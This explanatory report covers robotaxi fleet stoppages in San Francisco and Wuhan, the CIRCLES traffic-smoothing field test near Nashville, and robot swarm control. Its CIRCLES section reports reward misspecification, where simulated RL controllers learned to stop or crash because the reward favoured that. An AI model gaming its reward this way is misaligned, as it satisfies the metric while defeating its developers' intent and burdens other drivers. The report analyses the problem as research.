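| 5:46 p.m. | Mayor Daniel Lurie texts Waymo's chief executive that a car is blocking a fire truck |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives more reports of Waymo cars in the way than at any other time that day |
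| 8:24 p.m. | Waymo's chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and crews had to retrieve it after the others. Some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, mistakenly reports the number of stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

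Waymo first claimed that the number of stops was confidential, then released it three weeks later. It argued in its filing that the event raised no safety issue for the regulator to address, which is hard to accept given that an ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city's records are incomplete because dispatchers and bus drivers had more urgent work than documenting robotaxis. The blackout would also have disrupted traffic without the robotaxis, but the city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six the previous Saturday. In seven of the 42, a Waymo car blocked a public transit vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes.

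### Why the remote assistants fell behind

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), Waymo says it plans staffing from past requests by city, time of day and expected mileage. Agents normally answer in seconds, and the car usually resolves its question before they reply.

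Cars can share agents as long as they need help at different times. If a fleet makes 50 independent requests a minute on average, it will rarely make more than 70, so a modest reserve is enough. But in a blackout, hundreds of cars request help with the same problem within minutes.

Once requests arrive faster than agents can answer them, the wait keeps growing. Suppose ten agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they handle 20 a minute. If 30 a minute arrive, the backlog grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes. The waiting cars block intersections, which creates more confusing situations and probably more requests.

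Waymo's published figures don't fully explain the overload. Even if its cars had crossed all 7,000 dark signals between noon and 6 p.m. and asked for confirmation at every one, they would have averaged only 19 requests a minute, which ten agents could handle at 30 seconds each. The requests must have been heavily bunched, or each one took much longer than usual, or few of the agents on duty could answer them. A shortage of qualified agents is possible because Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because Waymo hasn't published the number of requests. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies the office questioned refused to say how often their cars need remote help.

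Suspending the service stopped new rides but did not immediately clear the streets, because the cars still had to park or cross the same dark intersections to reach a depot.

### A hundred stopped taxis in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, cars from Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go (called Luobo Kuaipao in China), began stopping in the middle of Wuhan's roads. The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026) describes cars that did not try to pull over, some of them in the middle lanes of ring roads.

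The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic and called the police instead. Internet Info Agency (2026) reports that some cars stood on the Third Ring expressway for more than half an hour. The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* cites local media reports that the longest wait was nearly two hours.

Some passengers reached support much more easily than others. One pressed the emergency button, reached an agent within seconds and left the car, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026). The screen had shown that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody had come after ten. Another passenger's emergency calls kept cutting off, and he had to ring the customer hotline more than 20 times before anyone answered (ifeng's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营*, 2026).

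Reports conflict on whether there were collisions. Wang (2026), in *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, mentions videos of cars hit from behind, and Internet Info Agency also reports rear-end collisions. Swissinfo's *China vuelve a conceder permisos para ‘robotaxis’ tras incidente en Wuhan* states there were no accidents. The police said only that nobody was injured, which is compatible with minor collisions. Some collisions probably happened, but nobody has published a count.

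### What the police found and what others inferred

Wuhan's traffic police gave "system failure" as their preliminary finding and said the investigation was continuing. The phrase could refer to software in the cars, Baidu's servers or the network between them.

Press accounts are more specific but have weaker support. ifeng attributes the event to a fault in the cloud system, meaning Baidu's central computers, but names no source. The agent who answered the emergency call told the passenger it was a "network fault". Experts cited by Internet Info Agency suspected a broken communication link, while an industry insider quoted in FintecDaily thought a safety self-check had stopped the cars. These explanations could all be true if the cars lost their connection and a self-check then stopped them. But at least one car could still place a call, so not every car can have lost its connection completely.

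Baidu had not published the cause or described its repairs by early September 2026, according to FintecDaily. A city transport official had promised in April that the findings would be public. Without them, other operators can't check whether their own fleets have the same weakness.

The size of the fleet is also uncertain. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* reports more than 1,000 driverless cars in Wuhan. The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026) says that "hundreds" left the city's streets during the safety review, and Swissinfo puts Apollo Go's whole fleet, in more than a dozen cities, at hundreds. Reports of the number of stopped cars also vary, from dozens in Electronic Times' *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (2026) to the traffic police officer's "at least 100".

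The likely cause depends on what share of the cars on the road stopped. If 100 of 1,000 cars stopped, the fault probably affected one group, such as the cars in one area or on one software version. If only 150 cars were on the road that evening, the fault affected most of them, and a central failure becomes more likely.

Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan on April 1. China then stopped issuing new robotaxi licences, so no company could add cars or enter new cities. It gradually resumed issuing them after an industry-wide review ended in late June. Baidu's cars reappeared in Wuhan in July, some with safety drivers, and by early August people could book rides in three outlying districts. In one of them, Caidian, some users waited a long time without getting a car.

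### Why a hundred stops are worse than one

The usual definition of a minimal risk condition covers a single vehicle. When one taxi stops in a traffic lane, other drivers go around it and the operator sends a crew. If 100 taxis stop and the operator has ten crews that need half an hour per car, the last passenger waits five hours, even if the crews don't get stuck in traffic. The cars can also trap each other. Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so someone had to work out which to move first. This is difficult for remote assistants who handle each car separately.

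To see how much a common-cause failure changes the odds, suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in any given hour, independently of the others. On average, one car stops per hour. The probability that exactly 100 stop in the same hour is

P = C(1000, 100) × 0.001¹⁰⁰ × 0.999⁹⁰⁰ ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶¹,

where C(1000, 100) is the number of ways to choose 100 cars out of 1,000. In practice, this never happens.

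Now add a shared fault, for instance in a central server, that stops every car and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in any hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the probability of at least one mass stoppage within T years is

1 − e^(−0.0876·T).

The chance of the shared fault happening at least once is 8% in one year, 35% in five and 58% in ten. Yet it raises each car's hourly chance of stopping only from 0.1% to about 0.101%, so an operator who tracks stops per car would hardly notice it. Making each car's own faults ten times rarer wouldn't make the shared fault any less likely.

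### Letting the car decide

Waymo has made two changes since the blackout. An alert now warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and Waymo can mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request confirmation less often. Both are sensible responses to a power cut, but the second would not help a fleet that had lost its connection, because it relies on a message reaching the car.

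A car without a connection needs its own fallback. Waymo says its cars can continue driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Nuro, another developer, told the senator's office that its vehicles come to a "safe state", a term that does not specify whether they would first leave the traffic lane.

When a car decides locally, no human checks its decision. If that check prevents one bad crossing in every 1,000, skipping it at 7,000 dark signals would mean seven bad crossings. But the check can also introduce errors. *Remote Back Seat Operators* describes an NTSB investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a stopped school bus after a remote assistant gave it incorrect information. Letting the car decide seems the better choice for a dark traffic light, which every human driver has to handle alone.

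Pulling off the road would have helped more in Wuhan than anything else, provided the cars could still detect their surroundings and steer. This is harder for a whole fleet. The 829 cars in San Francisco's blackout area would fill about 5 km of kerb if parked end to end at 6 m each. They would also need different destinations, or they would queue for the same space. The Cruise crash showed that a car that has just hit something shouldn't pull over until someone has checked underneath it.

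A robotaxi can wait in traffic only as long as its battery lasts. After the fireworks on July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in a jam near San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of charge and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. The changes made after the blackout targeted dark traffic lights, which did not cause this jam.

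### Spare staff, smaller groups and early pauses

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures (Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026). A full backup would be very expensive, because giving each of the 829 cars its own agent would have taken about 760 more agents than the 70 Waymo usually has on duty, and the extra agents would have had nothing to do on most days. A smaller on-call reserve is more realistic, but it has to start work within minutes. Waymo can also shift work between its four centres, which helps if one centre fails but adds no capacity when all four are busy. Extra agents can't advise cars that have lost their connection.

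Operators can also keep a fault from reaching every car by staging software updates. A new version goes to perhaps 1% of the fleet first, then 10%, and later the rest. If the update stops cars, it stops ten in a fleet of 1,000 before the others receive it. Staging also delays urgent safety fixes unless the operator makes an exception for them, and rushed fixes are the most likely to contain new faults. Nobody has publicly linked either stoppage to an update.

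The same idea works for servers and mobile networks. If the operator splits the 1,000 cars into ten groups, each with its own server and the same 1 in 100,000 hourly chance of failure, the chance of at least one server failing in a given year rises from 8% to 58%, but each failure stops only 100 cars. Since 100 stopped cars were enough to cause chaos in Wuhan, the groups should probably be smaller still, or mixed so that neighbouring cars belong to different ones. Separate servers don't help if they all run the same faulty program.

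The simplest remedy is to take the cars off the road early. On December 20, Waymo had five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests. Suspending the service at 3 p.m., when its own facilities lost power, would have meant losing three hours of rides in part of one city, though the case for doing so is clearer in hindsight because the cars were still coping at the time. By November 2026, Waymo was more willing to pause. *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the company suspended service there after cars got stuck on flooded streets. Days later, it agreed to stop before the next storm arrived, according to *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm* (St. Clair, 2026). A pause leaves passengers without a ride in bad weather, and some will travel with human drivers, who crash more often. For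 a few hours, that seems an acceptable trade for clear streets, but pausing early only works for emergencies that someone can foresee.

### Access for police and firefighters

San Francisco's 911 dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times during the blackout and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline failed because the blackout that stopped the cars also flooded Waymo with calls. Waymo had some warning of this, since dispatchers had made five calls in June 2025, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response.

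From July 2026, a California law required operators to connect first responders to a person within 30 seconds. That should help, but the person who answers can't always move the car. Firefighters first try hand signals, then speak to the company through the car. As a last resort, they can drive it themselves if the company releases control. Firefighters moved at least four driverless cars during the blackout, and Waymo knew about two of them.

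A release that worked without the company's approval would save time and wouldn't need a network. But it would also let anyone who obtained the key or code take a car, perhaps with a passenger inside, and it would leave firefighters doing the operator's work. The city would prefer to send its "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's incident response manager, Sam Cooper, would not commit to this (KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?*, 2026). Direct messages would be an easy way to keep more cars from driving towards a fire, though they can't move a car that is already stuck there.

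Philip Koopman, who works on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut the power and the mobile network together, and then remote assistants, blackout messages and the hotline would all fail. The cars would have to clear the road by themselves, and firefighters would need a way to move any that didn't. An operator could test whether the cars can clear the road by disconnecting a few dozen of them on an ordinary night, with a safety driver in each, and counting how many were still in a traffic lane ten minutes later.

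## One hundred cars trained to smooth highway traffic

A car affects the traffic behind it through how hard it brakes and how much room it leaves. In November 2022, the CIRCLES consortium, a group of universities and carmakers, tried to use this effect to smooth traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, for all drivers, including thousands who had no part in the experiment. It sent 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush, and for three days a learned controller set the speed of most of them.

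### How traffic waves grow

Dense traffic can stop and start with no accident or closed lane ahead. According to *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025), these stop-and-go waves can arise from human driving alone, mostly among cars in the same lane. One driver slows a little, the next notices late and slows more, and the slowdown grows as it passes backwards from car to car.

Suppose everyone is driving at 60 mph and each driver slows by 5% more than the driver ahead. If the first driver slows by 5 mph, the 14th car behind slows by about 10 mph, and the 50th slows by 5 × 1.05⁵⁰ ≈ 57 mph, so it almost stops.

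A car with spare room ahead can absorb a dip in speed. If the car in front drives 5 m/s slower for ten seconds, the gap shrinks by 50 m, and a follower with 50 m to spare doesn't have to brake. With one controlled car for every 24 human drivers, and each human driver amplifying the dip by 5%, the dip grows by a factor of 1.05²⁴ ≈ 3.2 between one controlled car and the next. The waves die out if each controlled car passes on less than 31% of the dip it receives. This is only a sketch, because real drivers vary and change lanes, but it gives a reason to expect that controlling 4% of the cars could smooth the traffic.

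An earlier experiment on a circular track supported the idea. After waves formed among 21 human drivers, one car switched to a hand-written speed rule. Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024) report in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* that this cut speed variance by 50–80% and fuel use by 20–40%. However, nobody on the track could overtake the controlled car or leave the road.

### A central planner and a hundred drivers

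*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that CIRCLES used on the highway. Most of the cars were Nissan Rogues, with some Toyotas and Cadillacs. A person in each car steered, while the controller handled only speed.

A central server ran a program called the Speed Planner, which estimated traffic conditions and sent target speeds to the cars over the mobile network. The cars reported their speeds and positions every second. For the rest of the traffic, the planner relied on a commercial data service that gave one average speed per minute for each road segment of about half a mile, about three minutes late. Waves typically travel backwards at around 5 m/s, so in three minutes a wave moves 900 m, which is more than the length of a segment. The planner therefore had to estimate where each wave had gone since the measurement.

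The cars relied on a central planner and did not send messages to each other, so a server problem could affect the whole fleet. On Wednesday the planner's server was offline for about ten minutes. On Thursday it responded slowly or not at all, because its database query had become too demanding. The team fixed this overnight by storing results for reuse, and on Friday all 100 Nissans ran the learned controller.

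Individual cars had faults too. The controller was supposed to work only westbound, the direction of the morning jam, but GPS noise could make a stationary car appear to be going the other way. On Monday, when five cars were testing the controller, the speed setting in one stopped car jumped to 59 mph. The car's factory cruise control, which keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, was still active.

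### Training in a single lane

Simulating the whole highway would have been slow, so the team trained the policy in a much simpler simulation with a single lane. The lead car replayed a speed profile the team had recorded in real traffic on Interstate 24. The controlled car followed it, and 24 simulated human drivers followed the controlled car. The team later added a model of lane changes to check how well the controllers handled cars cutting in.

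The simulated humans follow a formula called the Intelligent Driver Model:

acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²].

Here v is the driver's speed, v₀ is the speed they would choose on an empty road, and s is the gap to the car ahead. The constants a and δ set how quickly the driver accelerates. The desired gap s* grows with speed and with how fast the driver is closing on the car ahead. When s falls below s*, the last term exceeds 1 and the driver brakes. The team chose settings that make small disturbances grow, as they do in real traffic.

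The policy learned by proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. It drives through a batch of simulated traffic, and the algorithm compares the reward that followed each action with the reward it had expected. Actions that did better than expected become more probable. Because a single batch gives a noisy estimate, PPO limits how far the policy can change in one update. For each action it maximises

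min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A),

where A is how much better the action did than expected and ρ is its new probability divided by its old one. The clip function keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a typical value, making a good action more than 20% more probable brings no further benefit in that update.

### A reward that favoured stopping

At each step, the first type of controller received the reward

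r = −c₁·E − c₂·a² − c₃·O − c₄·(h/v),

where c₁ to c₄ are weights. E is the average rate of fuel use of the controlled car and the human drivers behind it. Including the others matters, because a car can save fuel for itself without helping anyone else. The term a² is the square of the car's acceleration, so one hard braking costs more than several gentle ones. O is 1 when the gap ahead is so small or so large that an override takes control, and 0 otherwise. The last term, the gap h divided by the speed v, is the following time in seconds, and it discourages the policy from dropping far behind. It applies only when the gap exceeds 10 m and the car is moving faster than 1 m/s.

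Without the terms for the gap, a car can score well by stopping. Jang and colleagues warn that the energy-optimal solution is "to simply come to a stop". A car that gets 35 miles per gallon at 60 mph burns 1.7 gallons an hour, while an idling car burns perhaps 0.3. Stopping therefore cuts the fuel penalty by more than 80%, and the simulated drivers behind have to stop and save fuel too. The team wanted low fuel use per mile, but the total fuel burned over a fixed stretch of road measures that only if the cars reach the end.

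This is an example of reward misspecification, where a policy scores well by doing something its developers did not want, because the reward leaves out part of their goal. Jang and colleagues list five versions of the controller, which show how often this happened:

| Version | Main changes | Result in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Penalties for the car's own fuel use and acceleration | Crashes and very large gaps |
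| 2 | A constant reward for each step, and a penalty for triggering an override | More crashes and large gaps, and usually worse fuel economy |
| 3 | Fuel use of all 25 cars, and a longer planning horizon | No crashes or stopping, 20% more miles per gallon overall, but always the largest gap allowed |
| 4 | A small penalty for large gaps, and target speeds from the planner | Reasonable gaps, 23% more miles per gallon |
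| 5, deployed | Control through the cruise control's settings, and a penalty for departing from the planner's speed | Reasonable gaps, 23% more miles per gallon |

The crashes in version 1 make sense because every step brought a penalty and a crash ended the run. If the penalty is half a point per step and 1,000 steps remain, crashing avoids a loss of 500 points. The constant reward in version 2 should have made it worthwhile to keep driving, yet the crashes continued. They ended with version 3, which changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which one stopped them.

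All this happened in simulation, so nobody was hurt. A policy that only wastes a few minutes of other people's time would be harder to notice than one that causes a crash.

### Controlling the car or its cruise control

Versions 1 to 4 output an acceleration, which the car then carries out. In the later ones, two overrides can replace the policy's command. The one that prevents collisions estimates how soon the car would hit the vehicle ahead, but first exaggerates the car's own speed v:

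closing speed = v·(1 + 4/30) + 1 − v_lead.

If the gap divided by this inflated closing speed is six seconds or less, the car brakes at 3 m/s². When both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the inflated closing speed is 34 + 1 − 30 = 5 m/s, so the car brakes at any gap of 6 × 5 = 30 m or less, which is one second of travel. An ordinary time-to-collision rule would never trigger in this case, even with 1 m between the cars, because their true closing speed is zero.

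The same rule is very cautious when the car ahead is slower. If that car is doing 20 m/s, the threshold rises to 90 m. Braking at about 0.6 m/s² would be enough to match its speed within that distance, but the override brakes five times as hard. This is safe for the controlled car but unhelpful for the traffic behind, because sudden braking starts waves. Penalising the policy whenever the override triggers therefore serves both comfort and the project's aim of smoothing traffic.

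The other override makes the car accelerate when the gap exceeds both 120 m and six seconds of travel. Neither override has a safety proof like the one for a control barrier function. The collision override mainly helped with training, since the real cars had other protections.

Lee and colleagues point out that a controller that commands acceleration directly has to ignore the car's own acceleration commands, including those from its safety systems. The version that ran on the Nissans avoids this problem by changing two settings that a driver could change with buttons on the steering wheel: the maximum speed and the following gap, which can be about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. The factory cruise control then uses its radar to decide how to accelerate and brake. The learned policy receives a signal for whether there is a car within about 80 m ahead, but not the distance to it.

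This gave the policy less control, but it kept the factory protections and let the team equip nearly 100 cars instead of a few. It also created a new reality gap, because the simulator needed a model of the factory system. The team fitted its model to a Nissan Leaf and assumed it would be close enough for the other cars.

After test drivers complained about comfort, the team limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's recent average, and always to between 20 and 73 mph. A useful side effect of the 20 mph minimum was that the policy could no longer command a complete stop, regardless of the reward.

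### Savings in simulation

The deployed controller combined two policies, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. Jang and colleagues tested each policy, the combination and several hand-written controllers in simulated traffic with 4% of the cars controlled. The table shows the fuel saved per mile across all the cars, with the change in average speed in brackets. The simulations used one of two versions of the Speed Planner that the team later merged. The row for the combination is calculated from the miles per gallon in the paper.

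| Controller | Bottleneck (12 mph) | Traffic wave (40 mph) | Free flow (72 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-speed policy | 6.7% (+8.7%) | 18.5% (−1.7%) | 25.1% (−27.5%) |
| High-speed policy | 0.9% (+3.2%) | −1.4% (+0.1%) | 0.0% (+0.3%) |
| Both, as deployed | 2.9% (+9.2%) | 17.5% (−2.1%) | 0.0% (+0.3%) |
| A hand-written controller | 4.0% (+3.9%) | 10.7% (−0.7%) | 14.5% (−11.5%) |

The largest fuel saving, 25%, is the least useful because any driver could achieve much of it by driving slowly, without a neural network. The low-speed policy achieved it in free-flowing traffic, where there are no waves to smooth, partly by slowing everyone from 72 to 52 mph. The energy a car uses per mile to overcome air resistance grows with the square of its speed, so this slowdown cut it by nearly half.

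In free flow, the low-speed policy would also cost most of the people affected more than it saved them. Suppose fuel costs $3.50 a gallon and a driver values their time at $15 an hour. Over 10 miles in free flow, the policy saves 24 cents of fuel but adds more than three minutes, worth 79 cents. In the traffic wave, the deployed combination saves 16 cents and adds 20 seconds, worth 8 cents. The reward contained no direct term for anyone's travel time, so it gave training no basis for treating the two cases differently. The developers noticed the slowdown in their results and used the other policy at higher speeds, where it saves no fuel but keeps up with traffic.

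The simulated fuel savings depend heavily on which recorded drive the lead car replays. The combination saved 2.9% at the bottleneck and 17.5% in the traffic wave, where it saved 23% with the other planner. In another congested example, it raised miles per gallon by 9.1%, or about 8% less fuel. The hand-written controller did better than the combination at the bottleneck but worse in the wave, so learning seems to have helped in some traffic but was not essential.

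All these numbers also depend on the assumption that real drivers behave like the Intelligent Driver Model. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* notes that the model may not represent collective traffic well, which weakens any conclusion about real roads drawn from simulation alone. This matters more here than in most simulations because the savings come mainly from how the simulated human drivers react.

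### What happened on the road

A network of 276 cameras on tall poles recorded every vehicle on 4.2 miles of the highway. The cameras produced about 600,000 vehicle tracks each morning, although the average track lasted only 18 seconds, partly because bridges interrupted the view. The team estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its type, speed and acceleration, and from the slope of the road.

Nobody can know how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars. Jang and colleagues acknowledge this "absence of a counterfactual" and call their findings preliminary. As a substitute, they grouped vehicles by their distance behind the nearest active controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday to Friday. If the controlled cars absorb waves, vehicles just behind them should move more steadily than those far behind.

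Close behind a controlled car, speeds varied less and vehicles burned less fuel. Among vehicles travelling below 23 m/s on Friday, the team's measure of the spread of speed and acceleration was 29% smaller within 300 m of a controlled car than between 300 and 600 m. These patterns are consistent with the controllers working, but there are other explanations.

The fuel figures measure consumption per unit of time, and vehicles near a controlled car were also slower. A vehicle that gets 35 miles per gallon burns 1.14 gallons an hour at 40 mph and 0.86 at 30 mph, which is a quarter less per hour but the same amount for the trip. Drivers' fuel costs depend on consumption per mile. Jang and colleagues do not report a saving per mile, and the road results are weak evidence of one.

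Congestion also brings vehicles closer to controlled cars. If one car in 25 is controlled, and cars are 20 m apart in a jam but 50 m apart in free flow, the controlled cars are on average 500 m apart in the jam and 1,250 m apart in free flow. Vehicles close behind a controlled car are thus more likely to be in a jam, and therefore slower, whatever the controller does. Looking only at speeds below 23 m/s removes part of this effect. That makes the Friday comparison the most convincing of the road results, though it covers a single hour and comes without a margin of error.

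The share of controlled cars was probably also lower than the 4% in simulation. They supplied about 1% of the data points recorded over the whole week in both directions. Their share must have been higher in the westbound rush, but perhaps still below 4%.

### Three mornings and several controllers

Jang and colleagues consider comparisons between days unreliable because traffic varies so much from day to day. They still compare Friday with Tuesday, when bad weather kept the main fleet off the road. Tuesday's data formed two clusters, at around 10 m/s and 30 m/s, a pattern typical of stop-and-go traffic. The clusters were less distinct on Friday, but the bad weather could have contributed to that difference. Tuesday also had some controlled cars, since the team's schedule lists eight Nissans testing the learned controller that day.

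During the same week, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, ran a hand-written controller on a single car in one of the highway's four lanes and found that it reduced oscillations in speed. If they are right, eight test cars could have altered Tuesday's traffic, and cars with other controllers could account for part of any improvement later in the week. Lee and colleagues designed the system so that the team could use one day's data to choose the next day's controller, which was sensible for getting a new system working but made it hard to measure the effect of any one controller.

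The Speed Planner team makes a stronger claim. *Hierarchical Speed Planner for Automated Vehicles*, its summary of the field test, reports that traffic density fell by 8% overall and by 52% while congestion was forming at bottlenecks. The summary does not specify what traffic the team used for comparison. Density alone is also ambiguous, because the number of cars passing a point per hour is

flow = density × speed.

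If the flow stayed the same, 8% lower density means cars drove almost 9% faster. If the speed stayed the same, it means 8% fewer cars came through, perhaps because fewer people drove to work that day.

A proper test would switch the controllers on and off at random over many mornings. If fuel use per mile normally varies by 10% from morning to morning, the team would need about 63 mornings with the controllers on and 63 with them off to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5% saving. Switching within each morning would reduce that number, provided the team left time for the effects of each switch to clear. In 2022 the team also lacked a long record of ordinary mornings for comparison, because the camera network was only completed that October, according to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023).

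Later studies have better data but still don't settle the matter. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) generates more than 500,000 vehicle trajectories from recordings of the same 4.2 miles on weekday mornings over nine weeks in 2024, excluding holidays and days with major disruptions. Such data can help researchers estimate how much pollution the waves cause, and so the most that smoothing could prevent, but not how much the 100 cars prevented.

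Three years after the Nashville test, *Incorporating Ephemeral Traffic Waves in A Data-Driven Framework for Microsimulation in CARLA* (2025) argues that there is still a "fundamental gap" in evaluating such methods under realistic traffic. It addresses this gap with a simulator that surrounds one car with traffic matching densities recorded on a real road. This should make simulated tests more realistic than those on a ring or a single lane, but the surrounding drivers are still simulated.

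The evidence makes it plausible that the cars damped some traffic waves, but it does not support any particular figure for the fuel they saved on the road.

### The drivers behind

The people in the controlled cars had agreed to take part, and they could brake or take over. Of the 702 people who answered the recruitment call, 170 attended a training session. The camera network records more than 150,000 vehicles a day. The people in those vehicles had no such control over the experiment, and asking each of them for permission would have been impossible.

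The team may not have needed permission, since every driver affects the drivers behind and nobody needs consent to leave a two-second gap. *Designing, simulating, and performing the 100-AV field test* (2024) also describes how the team simulated its routes in advance to check their effect on congestion. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the project, expected less fuel use, cleaner air and less wear, and said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that "those benefits apply to all vehicles on the road".

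A hundred cars under one planner can slow several lanes at once, which a hundred cautious drivers can't. The team assigned its cars to lanes 2, 3 and 4 of a road with four or five lanes in each direction, so a driver stuck behind one might have had few ways around. The benefits may also be positive on average without reaching everyone. A commuter who is late for work and a haulier who pays for diesel would weigh 20 seconds against 16 cents differently, and the developers chose for both of them when they set the weights in the reward.

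Variable speed limits do something similar more openly. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describes a learned system that changes the posted limit on the same highway. Drivers can see the sign, know that an authority wants them to slow down, and complain to it. They can also ignore the sign, which makes it less effective. A driver behind a controlled car, by contrast, sees only a slow car and has to slow down or change lanes.

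Public approval and a roadside notice would be enough for a five-day test at ordinary highway speeds with a trained person in every controlled car. A permanent system needs more. It may not be far off technically, because the deployed controller works through cruise control that many cars already have. If controlling 4% of cars is enough to smooth traffic, a carmaker could change traffic for the other 96% with a software update. Before allowing that, a road authority should limit how much the controlled cars may delay others and require the operator to publish travel times and fuel use per mile for the vehicles behind the controlled cars.

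## Robot swarms without a central controller

Each robot in a swarm acts on what it senses nearby, without a central server like the one that guided the hundred cars near Nashville. No part of the system has information about the whole group. Developers therefore have to find rules for a single robot that also work well when dozens of robots follow them at once. So far, they have done this mostly in simulations and laboratories.

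### Three rules for a flock

In 1987, the computer graphics researcher Craig Reynolds made simulated birds flock using three rules: keep apart from close neighbours, match their direction and stay together. Engineers still build on these rules. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (Shrestha, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) uses them to control simulated robots 6 cm long.

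A simple version of the rules changes the velocity vᵢ of robot i at every step:

new vᵢ = vᵢ + a·Σ(xᵢ − xⱼ)/dᵢⱼ² + b·(v̄ − vᵢ) + c·(x̄ − xᵢ).

Here xᵢ is the robot's position, dᵢⱼ is its distance from neighbour j, and v̄ and x̄ are the average velocity and position of its neighbours. The a term pushes the robot away from each neighbour, twice as hard at half the distance. The b term turns it towards their average direction, and the c term pulls it towards the middle of the group.

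Suppose robots A and B are driving in the same direction at 1 m/s, with B 1 m ahead. Robot C is 2 m to the left of A and is driving away from both. With a = 0.2, b = 0.2 and c = 0.1, one step changes their velocities as follows. The first number in each pair is the forward component and the second is the leftward component.

| Robot | Position (m) | Old velocity (m/s) | Keep apart | Match direction | Stay together | New velocity (m/s) |
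|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (−0.20, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.10) | (0.05, 0.10) | (0.75, 0.10) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.24, −0.08) | (−0.10, 0.10) | (−0.10, 0.10) | (1.04, 0.12) |
| C | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (−0.04, 0.18) | (0.20, −0.20) | (0.05, −0.20) | (0.21, 0.78) |

A slows down and B speeds up slightly, so the gap between them starts to widen at 0.29 m/s. C begins to turn the way the others are going, and they turn a little towards C. No robot needs a leader or a plan for the group.

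The weights a and c determine how far apart the robots settle. For two robots at distance d, the push is a/d and the pull is c·d. These balance at d = √(a/c), or 1.4 m with the weights above. Quadrupling a would double that spacing.

In this formula, the other two terms can outweigh the preference for keeping apart. Shrestha and colleagues treat separation as a limit instead. Their robots use control barrier functions, safety filters that let a gap shrink only at a decreasing rate. Each robot plans two seconds ahead and exchanges its planned path with up to five of its nearest neighbours.

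### Learning among learners

A set of hand-written rules suits one kind of behaviour. A search team might have to spread out, gather around what it finds and then return together, and *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that each stage often needs its own rules. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several robots practise together for a shared or individual reward, so nobody has to write these rules.

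This is harder than training one robot because the others are learning too. Suppose robots A and B meet at a narrow doorway, and each can go or wait. Waiting earns nothing, going through while the other waits earns 1 point, and a collision costs 10. If B waits 95% of the time, going earns A an average of

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10 = 0.45 points,

so A learns to go. But B is learning from the same encounters, and may come to wait only 80% of the time. Going now earns A 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 points. The doorway looks exactly the same to A, but the action that training had just taught it has become a mistake. Researchers call such a problem non-stationary.

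A common remedy is to train the robots with information they won't have later. A second network, often called a critic, receives the positions and actions of all the robots and estimates how good the situation is. It can attribute robot A's lost points to a change in robot B's behaviour. Developers use the critic's estimates to improve each robot's policy, then discard the critic after training. On the real robots, each policy receives only its own robot's sensor readings and any messages from neighbours.

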